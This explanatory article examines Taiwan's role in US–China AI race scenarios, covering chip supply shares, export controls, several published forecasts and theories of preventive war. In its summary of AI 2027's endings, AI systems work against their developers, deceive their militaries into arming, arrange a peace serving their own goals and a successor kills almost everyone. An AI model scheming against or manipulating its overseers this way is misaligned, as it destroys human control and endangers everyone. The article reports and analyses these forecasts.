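# Taiwan as a flashpoint in scenarios of a US–China AI race

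## Why Taiwan matters to the AI race

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people off the south-east coast of China, which claims it as Chinese territory. Its factories make most of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so the island appears in several race scenarios, which are published narratives or forecasts in which the United States and China compete to build the most capable AI first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In some of these scenarios, China falls behind and its leaders consider blockading or invading Taiwan. To judge whether AI competition is a plausible cause of such a crisis, readers need to know what the dispute was about before the chips became important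 and how much of the supply comes from the island.

### The dispute

In 1949 the Chinese Communists won a civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing. The defeated Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never governed the island, which spent decades under martial law and is now a democracy with its own elections, army and currency. Beijing still seeks unification. Bloomberg Economics, which published a set of Taiwan scenarios in February 2026, describes President Xi Jinping as tying unification to his own legacy and to the Communist Party's legitimacy. Xi regards the earlier policy of economic incentives as a failure and has turned to pressure, increasing military activity around the island and trying to win over Taiwan's few diplomatic allies. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now far outclass Taiwan's in numbers and quality.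 US officials say the PLA has orders to be able to take Taiwan by 2027.

Opinion in Taiwan has moved the other way. Polls show that most residents identify as Taiwanese rather than Chinese, and voters have repeatedly elected presidents from the traditionally pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party. The current president, Lai Ching-te, has largely avoided pushing for formal independence. The opposition Kuomintang, which controls the legislature, wants more engagement with Beijing and has resisted higher defence budgets.

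The United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979 to establish them with Beijing. It still sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would fight for the island. This policy, "strategic ambiguity", is meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its own protection. As president he has returned to the usual ambiguity, though Bloomberg Economics sees little reason to think his scepticism has faded.

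### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

In an invasion, China would land troops to take Taiwan. There might be little warning, because China exercises around the island so often that it could gather a fleet under the pretext of a drill. In the first days, according to Bloomberg Economics, China would launch a massive wave of strikes on Taiwan and perhaps on nearby US bases, carry out cyberattacks, and cut undersea cables. Chinese forces would probably also close the sea and air around the island to keep reinforcements out.

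A blockade of Taiwan would use military force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving the island, without landing troops. In the first week, Chinese warships and aircraft would turn traffic back, and Beijing would threaten to escalate unless Taipei accepted unification on Chinese terms. According to *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, such an operation would be unprecedented for China. Chinese commanders would have to run a joint military campaign while coordinating law enforcement and maritime militia.

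In a quarantine, China would use its coast guard or customs inspections to control traffic to Taiwan, and would present this as law enforcement. According to CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, the aim is to show that China controls the island's traffic, most of which could continue. China would announce new customs rules, and its coast guard would intercept ships that ignored them. No shots might be fired in the first week. Taiwan News summarised two versions. In the milder one, Beijing begins to scale back after about a week if most companies comply, but keeps a large presence around the island for weeks more. In the harsher one, cargo bound for any part of Taiwan must be reported to the Chinese authorities in advance, and more than ten Chinese vessels gather around the port of Kaohsiung alone.

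China has already laid some of the groundwork for a quarantine of Taiwan. Since February 2024, its coast guard has patrolled more regularly around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island close to the mainland. CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* cites official Chinese media as saying that the same model could extend to the entire Taiwan Strait. According to Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a consultancy's note on Chinese radio requests to passing ships, a full quarantine would have to go further and combine inspections, boardings, searches and seizures.

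The line between a quarantine and a blockade is blurry. A new customs authority could serve as the pretext for either, so they differ in who stops the ships and how many get through. The distinction matters a good deal for American policy. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of US experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

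### The route of an AI chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the Blackwell, one of the main chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia has no chip factory, or fab, of its own, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields multiple logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC makes the Blackwell's dies with a 4-nanometre-class process. Such numbers now name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

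The logic dies need fast memory beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest, according to the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

Advanced packaging joins logic and memory. A top-end Blackwell contains two large dies and eight stacks of memory, which TSMC connects using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported in late 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so Blackwell dies from TSMC's Arizona fab had to cross the Pacific for packaging. Specialist firms, including Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor, also package and test chips. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then build the chips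 into servers for data centres, though much of this work happens in North America.

Taiwan does most of the fabrication and nearly all of the packaging of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. At any moment, roughly four months' worth of AI chips is between die fabrication and shipment.

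Packaging may be a tighter constraint than wafer production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, laptops and ordinary servers. By that count, world output was some 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, so AI's share was around 400,000 a year, or 33,000 a month. TSMC expects its Arizona site to produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. A full Arizona campus could therefore have come close to making enough wafers for the AI industry of 2025, although that industry has grown since and Apple and others want the same fabs. The wafers would still have needed packaging to become usable AI chips.

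### How much of the supply is Taiwanese

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking run from 56% to 92%. Most of the spread comes from what each one counts.

The highest figure is also the most dated. Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report* attributes it to the US Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group, who put 92% of the capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. That left none in the United States, where TSMC and Intel now both have advanced production. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, from May 2026, puts the share of the most advanced logic chips physically made in Taiwan at about 90%. Epoch AI's figure is also about 90%, but it measures TSMC's share of advanced fabrication, including at its fabs outside Taiwan.

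Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share at 62% because it counts every producer's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips as of 2024. Intel and Samsung account for much of the rest of that capacity but make few of the leading AI chips, so the figures near 90% are a better guide to the AI race. According to an assessment reported by Taipei Times (2026), TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, and is a "single point of dependency". The more common term is chokepoint, a place or firm in a supply chain that can't be replaced quickly, so cutting it off stops the rest of the chain.

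DW, the German broadcaster, credited Taiwan with nearly two-thirds of global semiconductor output in 2025. That is probably a share of contract manufacturing, where TSMC alone earns about 70% of world revenue. It cannot be a share of all chipmaking capacity if Taiwan has 62% of cutting-edge capacity and, as Bloomberg Economics also estimates, 31% of capacity for less advanced chips.

Forecasts differ because they cover different processes and companies. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, collects three. The market-research firm TrendForce defines "advanced" processes broadly enough to include GlobalFoundries, an American company that does no leading-edge work. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) counts only the 2-to-6-nanometre generations and assumes that every announced fab opens on time. Taiwan's economics ministry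 includes only TSMC.

| What the percentage measures | Taiwan | United States | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced logic chips, by place of manufacture | about 90% | not given | not given | Stimson Center |
| World capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, 2024 | 62% | not given | not given | Bloomberg Economics |
| World capacity at 2 to 6 nanometres, forecast for 2029 | 61% | 16% | South Korea 11%, Japan 7%, Ireland 4%, China 1% | ITRI, in Tung |
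| World capacity for "advanced" processes, forecast for 2030 | 56% (68% in 2021) | 24% (18% in 2021) | China 7%, South Korea 7%, Japan 2% | TrendForce, in Tung |
| TSMC's own advanced capacity, forecast for 2030 | 85% | 15% | none given | Economics ministry, in Tung |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging plants, late 2025 | all | none | none | I-Connect007 |

The ministry's forecast dates from January 2026, when TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona. In July the company added $100 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the enlarged plan and attributes the increase to a trade deal that Washington and Taipei reached that January. The American share may therefore exceed 15%, but not soon. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*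 (2026) reported on 5 December that only the first Arizona fab was making chips. That fab has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 and will supply Apple with more than 100 million chips this year. The City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

The rest of the site is years behind. TSMC is installing equipment in the second fab and plans to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027. It will start installing equipment in the third fab in September 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and that fab should reach volume production by the end of the decade. Work on the fifth fab began on 4 December, and it has no public production date. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona is in early construction, and I-Connect007 expected Amkor's packaging plant there to open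 in 2027 or 2028.

In a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026, in Chinese), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. TSMC is expanding its 2-nanometre process, the newest in volume production, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan. Some Taiwanese call the world's dependence on the island's chips a silicon shield, on the theory that it protects Taiwan from attack.

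### The export controls

Chinese AI developers get little of this supply. Since 2020 Washington has increasingly barred Chinese firms from having the most powerful data-centre chips made at foreign fabs. US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and now also ban sales of high-bandwidth memory. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the best machines and struggles to move beyond 7 nanometres without a high rate of defective chips. Goujon and colleagues put TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres at more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall in computing power by smuggling chips and renting foreign data centres. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in August 2026, would tighten the controls by pressing allies to stop servicing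 the foreign machines already in Chinese fabs.

### Cause, added motive or consequence

American AI companies therefore depend on Taiwan far more directly than their Chinese rivals do, so it is easy to imagine China moving against the island if it were losing the race. But three separate claims about AI's role in such a crisis are easy to confuse.

One claim is that Beijing blockades or attacks Taiwan because of the AI race and would otherwise have held off, at least at that time. Signs that Chinese leaders see an American lead in AI as intolerable, and action against Taiwan as a remedy, would support this claim.

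A more modest claim is that AI competition adds to motives Beijing already has. On this view, Xi or a successor wants the island for reasons that go back to 1949, and worry about AI affects when to move or whether to choose a quarantine over an invasion. This is easier to believe but harder to test, because China's military actions would look the same whatever the mix of motives.

Finally, a crisis with other causes could change the AI race. Bloomberg Economics singles out a political flashpoint, in which Beijing decides that Taiwan is about to declare independence, or to make its separation permanent in some other way, and attacks despite the risks. Such an attack could stop Taiwan's chip fabs even if AI played no part in Beijing's decision.

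## What the published scenarios say about Taiwan

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known race scenario, Chinese officials spend about eighteen months considering an attack on Taiwan but never launch one. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 to one of two endings. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote it as a forecast, not a recommendation, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Other writers have imagined China invading Taiwan in 2026, blockading it in 2034, or fighting over it for reasons that have little to do with AI.

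### Threats without an attack

Taiwan first comes up in the scenario in mid-2026. By then DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, largely because of US export controls. China relies on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier, which give it roughly 12% of the world's computing power for training and running AI. The country's leader has long distrusted software companies, but he now commits to a national AI programme. Chinese AI companies start to pool their research, and most new chips go to a data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other Party members discuss extreme ways to cancel out the West's lead in chips, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a full invasion.

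That passage is two short questions long, and the story then turns to spying. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal an OpenBrain model only once, so it waits for a better one than the current model. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both governments then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, not to get chips. Taiwan is an obvious place to do this because the two militaries already face each other there.

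By August 2027, AI systems are doing most of the AI research. American models speed up progress 25-fold and Chinese models 10-fold, and new export controls make the gap more likely to widen than narrow. Doves in Beijing suggest another theft, perhaps by placing people inside an American data centre. Hawks urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. The White House asks the Pentagon how it would strike Chinese data centres. China proposes an arms-control treaty without success, and in October it joins India, Israel, Russia and several European governments in calling for a pause.

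The hawks' figure covers all of TSMC, so it would include chips from the company's Arizona fabs, which an attack on Taiwan would not shut down. Those fabs may well still rely on Taiwanese packaging in the summer of 2027, so the hawks are roughly right about American dependence then, but their argument weakens with each plant that opens in the United States.

### What China does instead

The story splits after OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the race ending, the company continues anyway, and DeepCent is soon three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that the models may be dangerous in themselves. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the US president sees no reason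 to stop while he is winning.

In the race ending of "AI 2027", China never goes to war over Taiwan. In 2028 the AI systems on each side persuade their own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. The AIs then arrange a peace that serves their own interests. Each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

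In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to reassess the project. The company loses its lead because of the delay, but the US government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' compute, and by December 2027 it has five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that the United States will soon be impossible to catch. Its leaders want both sides to slow down, and they consider going to war if they cannot get a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". A note cites a report that compares AI rivalry to nuclear deterrence. The report describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

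Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but choose none of them. Washington tightens export controls and requires chips to report their location. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI warns that China might fight, possibly with nuclear weapons, if the Americans try to pull decisively ahead. The president tries anyway, betting that China will hold back or that he can strike a deal before any war goes nuclear. China does hold back, and the two countries sign a treaty in July. Two years later, an AI-assisted coup removes the Chinese Communist Party from power.

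"Anyway" implies that China had reasons to invade that had nothing to do with AI, and that AI would have been an additional motive or affected the timing. A note elsewhere in the story also presents a Taiwan crisis as something a president could expect to face regardless of AI. AI has just risen to second place among the US administration's priorities, and the note suggests that the top priority might be an arms build-up around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home.

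"AI 2027" does not explain why China never attacks. Some readers have found this hard to believe, given how much the Chinese leaders in the story fear an American lead. One possible reason is that an attack on Taiwan would take effect too slowly. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, only four months after the hawks make their argument. Destroying or cutting off TSMC's fabs would reduce the supply of new chips, but OpenBrain's existing data centres would keep running. Attacking the data centres or carrying out another theft would work faster. China's inaction makes less sense in the slowdown ending, where the race lasts longer and the Party eventually loses power. Its leaders could not have known that the treaty would lead to this, but they had already considered war to avoid a similar outcome.

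### Two dates that coincided

The worry that an AI race and a Taiwan war might coincide predates *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, raised it in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AGI in about 2027, and people who study the Taiwan dispute often named 2027 as the year by which China would be ready to invade. He thought this overlap would grow as the world took notice of AGI.

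Aschenbrenner compared Taiwan to Berlin in 1960, if Berlin had held most of the world's uranium. The most valuable material for a new weapon would then have been in a divided city that was already one of the most likely places for a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He saw a "real chance" that the last stage of the race to AGI would take place during a world war.

The analogy describes where the danger lies better than it describes what an invader would gain. An army that captured a uranium deposit could dig up the uranium, but one that captured a TSMC fab would also need the engineers who run it and a supply of foreign equipment, and the fab might not survive the fighting.

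Aschenbrenner also argued that countries would have strong reasons to strike first. Whoever built superintelligence could use it to design weapons or missile defences that left everyone else permanently behind, but this would take some time, and a rival would have to act before it was done. He was describing strikes on the data centres running the superintelligence, though. Destroying chip factories in Taiwan, which are further up the supply chain, would do little about a system that was already running.

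Aschenbrenner also believed that China could compete without Taiwan's fabs. If so, it is less likely to invade for the sake of chips, though it might still want to deprive the Americans of TSMC. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip offered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's equivalent. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He also thought China could steal the algorithms. He left open how many chips China could make, which may be the weak point in his argument, given how far SMIC and Huawei trail TSMC in capacity.

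The two dates have no common cause. The PLA's target year is its centenary, and being ready to take Taiwan is different from planning to do so. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, calls the match with AI forecasts a coincidence.

The projected date for advanced AI has also moved. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI when it published *AI 2027*, but its median estimates were somewhat later. Its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. The project presents this as what should happen, so it does not replace *AI 2027* as a forecast of how China would react to falling behind.

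If superintelligence arrives later, there is more time for a Taiwan crisis with ordinary causes to happen first. An attack on the fabs would also be more effective, because losing new chips does more damage over four years than over four months. The hawks who had a weak case in August 2027 would have a stronger one if they expected the race to last until 2030 or beyond.

### An invasion brought forward

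China invades Taiwan in *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), a short story posted on LessWrong three days after *AI 2027*. The story keeps most of the original's technical assumptions but changes the politics, to show that superhuman AI might not arrive this decade. Yitz did not consider this the most likely future, and the title is partly a joke, since the story includes a depression and a war.

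The scenario begins with a trade war that ruins many AI companies in 2025. By early 2026 the United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain scavenges old chips instead of ordering new ones. China relies on old and smuggled chips and cannot keep up. Late that year it invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than its leaders had planned. The United States stays out, partly because American politicians care less about Taiwan now that it sends the country so few chips.

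China wins quickly but does not get the chips, because TSMC's engineers destroy their factory before China can seize it. The United States and China both rush to build replacements, which will take more than four years even on the most optimistic projections. Until then, neither can increase its compute much. The US president also limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use, to leave some for other uses.

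AI continues to improve for a while because both companies can still find better algorithms. DeepCent builds a model slightly better than its best human researcher and steals most of what American companies discover. But the model makes research only three times faster, because thousands of copies tend to have the same ideas. Progress has nearly stopped by the end of 2027. Two governments could now agree to limit new fabs until researchers learn to make AI safe, and the story ends with some hope that they will.

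Yitz is unusually clear about the role of AI, which only brings the war forward. Without the race, China would have invaded a year or two later. China's plan fails because the invasion destroys what its leaders hoped to gain. A government that foresaw this would have no reason to invade sooner, unless it was content to slow both countries down in the race.

Some details of the story are weak. It treats TSMC as having one factory, but TSMC has several in Taiwan and one in Arizona, so sabotage would have to succeed in several places at once to have the same effect. The American decision to stay out also depends on a collapse in the chip trade. If the United States still bought most of its AI chips from Taiwan, it would have more at stake.

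In another scenario, cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, China blockades the island in 2034 after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. In *AI 2027*, similar cyberattacks lead both sides to move forces around Taiwan, but neither goes further. China responds to an attack on its AI industry in both scenarios, whereas the hawks propose that it would strike simply because it is behind. A crisis that began with such an attack would depend on American choices as much as on Chinese ones.

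### Wars that start for other reasons

The main criticism of these scenarios is that they overstate AI's role in a war over Taiwan. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, most AI forecasts assume that any such war would largely be about AI, but China's leaders might go to war before they or the Americans take AGI seriously. The post cites China's military build-up, its invasion barges and its landing exercises with civilian ferries. Xi Jinping, who was 72 when the post appeared, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Chinese leaders may also expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken China relative to the United States.

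Part of the complaint is that forecasters could reasonably ignore the chance of an unrelated war breaking out first if AGI were due in 2027, but have less excuse if it is due in the 2030s. When the post appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the 22% a little high and claimed no expertise on China. Even at half those odds, a war would be one of the larger uncertainties in a forecast of AI progress. The author asks forecasters who do not model a war to say so and to estimate how likely it is, and criticises the AI Futures Project for not doing so in its overall estimates of when AGI will arrive.

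This is a good criticism of the forecasts, but a little unfair to AI 2027. The post says the Chinese leaders in that scenario consider a blockade or invasion only in response to the American advantage in compute. It overlooks the scenario's remark that China was preparing to invade anyway, and its mention of an arms build-up. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that Beijing had other motives, but in their scenario those motives never lead to war.

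A war with other causes could still transform the AI race, and the post describes two ways this could happen that the longer scenarios leave out. In one, China blockades Taiwan or seizes some of its outlying islands, and the United States ends the crisis by loosening the export controls or giving China access to TSMC's technology. American leaders who did not yet believe in AGI might consider this a minor concession. China would then gain ground in the race, even though it hadn't started the crisis for that purpose.

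In the other, leaders come to believe in AGI when their countries are already at war. Each side might attack the other's fabs and data centres, start secret AI projects and leave little room for safety research or agreements. The sabotage could delay AGI considerably. Here the war makes AI competition more violent, which reverses the causal order in the hawks' argument.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, another LessWrong post, describes China starting a war over Taiwan while American forces are busy and the wars in Ukraine and between the United States and Iran continue. The United States has already moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. In the version that interests the author most, China wins control of Taiwan, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and China leads the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. AI is part of why the outcome matters so much, but the wars in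 the Middle East and Europe create China's opportunity. The author notes, as a reason to doubt the scenario, that an American victory in Iran could strengthen Washington's hold on the oil that China imports.

Readers replying to the post raise problems that it leaves open. One points out that China is the world's most important industrial power and the United States is a major buyer of its goods. A war that stopped this trade could set back AI in both countries, so China might win Taiwan and still not take the lead. Another reader asks Kokotajlo's group to revise its compute forecast for a case where the loss of Taiwan leaves the two countries about equal. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can spend months building a safer model because it has far more compute than its Chinese rival and can catch up afterwards. Without that advantage, both companies might be unwilling to stop, even with evidence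 that their AI was dangerous.

An invasion might also concentrate American AI in fewer hands. In *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a reader reworks the 2027 story's compute figures and suggests that US leaders might respond by immediately giving OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which would multiply OpenBrain's total by 2.5. In the original story, the government holds this measure in reserve and uses it only in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain could therefore speed up in the months after an invasion, even as the supply of new chips dried up.

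The table sets the scenarios side by side.

| Scenario | Who acts | Why | Means | Effect on the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, up to October 2027 | China and the United States | China lags in chips; after a theft and cyberattacks, each side wants to look serious | Talk of blockade or invasion; both move forces around Taiwan | None directly |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | China | It fears an American AI victory | Offers concessions for a pause | None; the United States refuses |
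| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China | It fears an American lead it cannot catch, and was preparing to invade already | Considers war, makes vague threats, later signs a treaty | The race continues until the treaty of July 2028 |
| *Situational Awareness* | Not specified | AGI and China's readiness to invade may arrive together | Possible world war; first strikes on data centres | Not worked out |
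| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China | It always planned to invade, and moves early because it lacks compute | Invasion in late 2026 | Compute stops growing for years and progress slows on both sides |
| Scenario cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | China | US cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects | Blockade in 2034 | Not given |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | China | Wars in Ukraine and Iran tie down the United States | War that brings Taiwan under Chinese control | China could lead by 2030 or earlier |

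### How the predictions for 2026 have turned out

Yitz's account of 2026 has mostly not come true. In the story, the United States loses its supply of Taiwanese chips early in the year, and a collapse in trade keeps it out of the war. As of 5 December, China had not invaded, trade had not collapsed, and the United States had signed its trade deal with Taipei. This is weak evidence about Yitz's judgement, since the story was only meant to describe a possible alternative.

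The 2027 story is harder to assess. Its one claim about Taiwan in 2026 is that some Party members discuss a blockade or invasion in response to the West's advantage in chips. Such a discussion would be secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took place. The circumstances that prompt it are easier to check, and the main ones are real: China is short of advanced chips, and American AI companies depend on TSMC. China's leading AI companies remain separate, but in the story they begin sharing their work in mid-2026 and merge over the following year, so that prediction could still come true.

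In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a review of the story's predictions for 2025. The chapters on 2025 contain no events involving Taiwan, so the review could not test this part of the forecast. The troop movements and the hawks' argument are set in February and August 2027.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

Writing a detailed story helps test an idea because writers have to decide what each side knows in a given month and what else it could do, which reveals gaps that a general warning would hide. In AI 2027, attacking Taiwan is one of several options for China, which tries the others first, including theft, sabotage and a treaty. Yitz's story shows how China could win the war but lose the chips. Kokotajlo's group defended its method by comparing it to the US military's practice of gaming out Taiwan scenarios.

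A scenario can show that events could happen in a certain order without showing that they are likely. A vivid one can make every step feel natural and so hide how quickly the odds fall as steps are added. A Chinese attack motivated by AI might require leaders in Beijing to believe that an American lead would be decisive, see no easier way to close the gap, expect the loss of Taiwan's chips to slow the United States in time, trust the PLA to succeed, and accept the risk of war with the United States. If, for illustration, each of these five conditions had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

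A low probability for one path to a crisis does not make a crisis unlikely, because there are many other paths. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes a war, but this is weak evidence that the forecast gave war a low probability. Each ending had to follow a single course of events, and *AI 2027* presents the result as one of many possible futures. It also describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the most dangerous months over Taiwan fall in the later, more speculative part.

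Some scenario writers do not aim for the most probable future. *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios, including a new slump in AI and an explosive acceleration. The five were chosen partly for their variety, so that governments could test policies against very different conditions. Counting how many such scenarios include a Taiwan war would show what their writers found useful to consider, but very little about how likely such a war is.

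The Taiwan scenarios are also not independent of one another. Yitz borrowed the technical assumptions of the 2027 scenario, and the reader who added an invasion started from its compute figures. If the original is wrong about how quickly AI will improve, or how much China's leaders will care, the others may be wrong in the same way.

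## When theory says a lagging state would attack

The hawks in *AI 2027* want China to move against Taiwan before the American lead in AI grows. Political scientists would call this a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks its enemy is about to strike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the American research organisation RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) count chip factories among the possible targets of preventive attacks on AI, along with data centres, power supplies and researchers.

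An attack on Taiwan would be unusual because a preventive attacker normally strikes the state it fears, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. China would fear the United States but attack an island it already wanted for other reasons.

### Why decline can lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result would both be better off agreeing to that result without fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger.

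Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each of them. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. In ten years its chance will be only 20%. Its rival could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would never concede more than 30. The declining state therefore attacks, because 50 now is better than at most 30 later. Both would do better with a permanent 60–40 split in the declining state's favour than with a war now, but the rival has no way to guarantee one. In this simple version, war follows when the shift in power (here 40 points) exceeds the combined losses from fighting (here 20). A concession that the rival could not take back later might still prevent the war.

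Superintelligence could produce a very large shift in power, and promises about its use would be hard to enforce. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether Washington could reassure Beijing by building a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The rule would also have to stop anyone from building a new system without it, and American leaders might refuse to accept such a strict limit. Delaney adds that the United States might leave China alone even if it could win any confrontation, because a confrontation would still be expensive. Chinese leaders would have to rely on Washington continuing to judge that a confrontation wasn't worth the expense.

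Fearon also described concessions that strengthen whoever receives them, and access to TSMC's best chips would be one. It would ease Beijing's fear of falling behind, but it would also help China get ahead, so Washington has a reason to withhold it.

Other scholars write about windows of opportunity, when a state has a military advantage that will fade, and windows of vulnerability, when it will be dangerously weak. Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that such windows make war more likely. Richard Ned Lebow had doubted in 1984 that leaders act on them as readily as theorists assume. Germany, for example, passed up a good chance to attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan, and fought a much stronger Russia in 1914.

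China's military has been gaining on the forces that might defend Taiwan, which is a reason for China to wait. But a growing American lead in AI would be a reason to attack sooner.

Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade can favour either peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that expects to keep buying what it needs has a lot to lose by fighting. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it loses that reason for restraint and also foresees its own decline. China has poor expectations of access to advanced chips, and a law such as the MATCH Act would make them worse. But China also sells manufactured goods to most of the world and imports food, fuel and raw materials, and a war over Taiwan would endanger all that trade. By Copeland's theory, Beijing therefore has a stronger reason for peace than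 for war unless it expects to be cut off from much more of its trade.

### Japan in 1941

Critics of export controls often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, four years into its war with China, Japan sent troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets and soon stopped oil sales in practice, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan had bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last about two years at most. Its naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American naval strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the US Pacific Fleet from interfering while it seized South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

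The parallel is somewhat persuasive because Washington is again withholding something an Asian rival considers vital, the rival's forces could reach a major source of it, and the rival may think its position will worsen with time. The same logic appears in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI and geopolitics. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator was applying a rule of the game, which reflects the designers' beliefs and isn't evidence of what Beijing would do.

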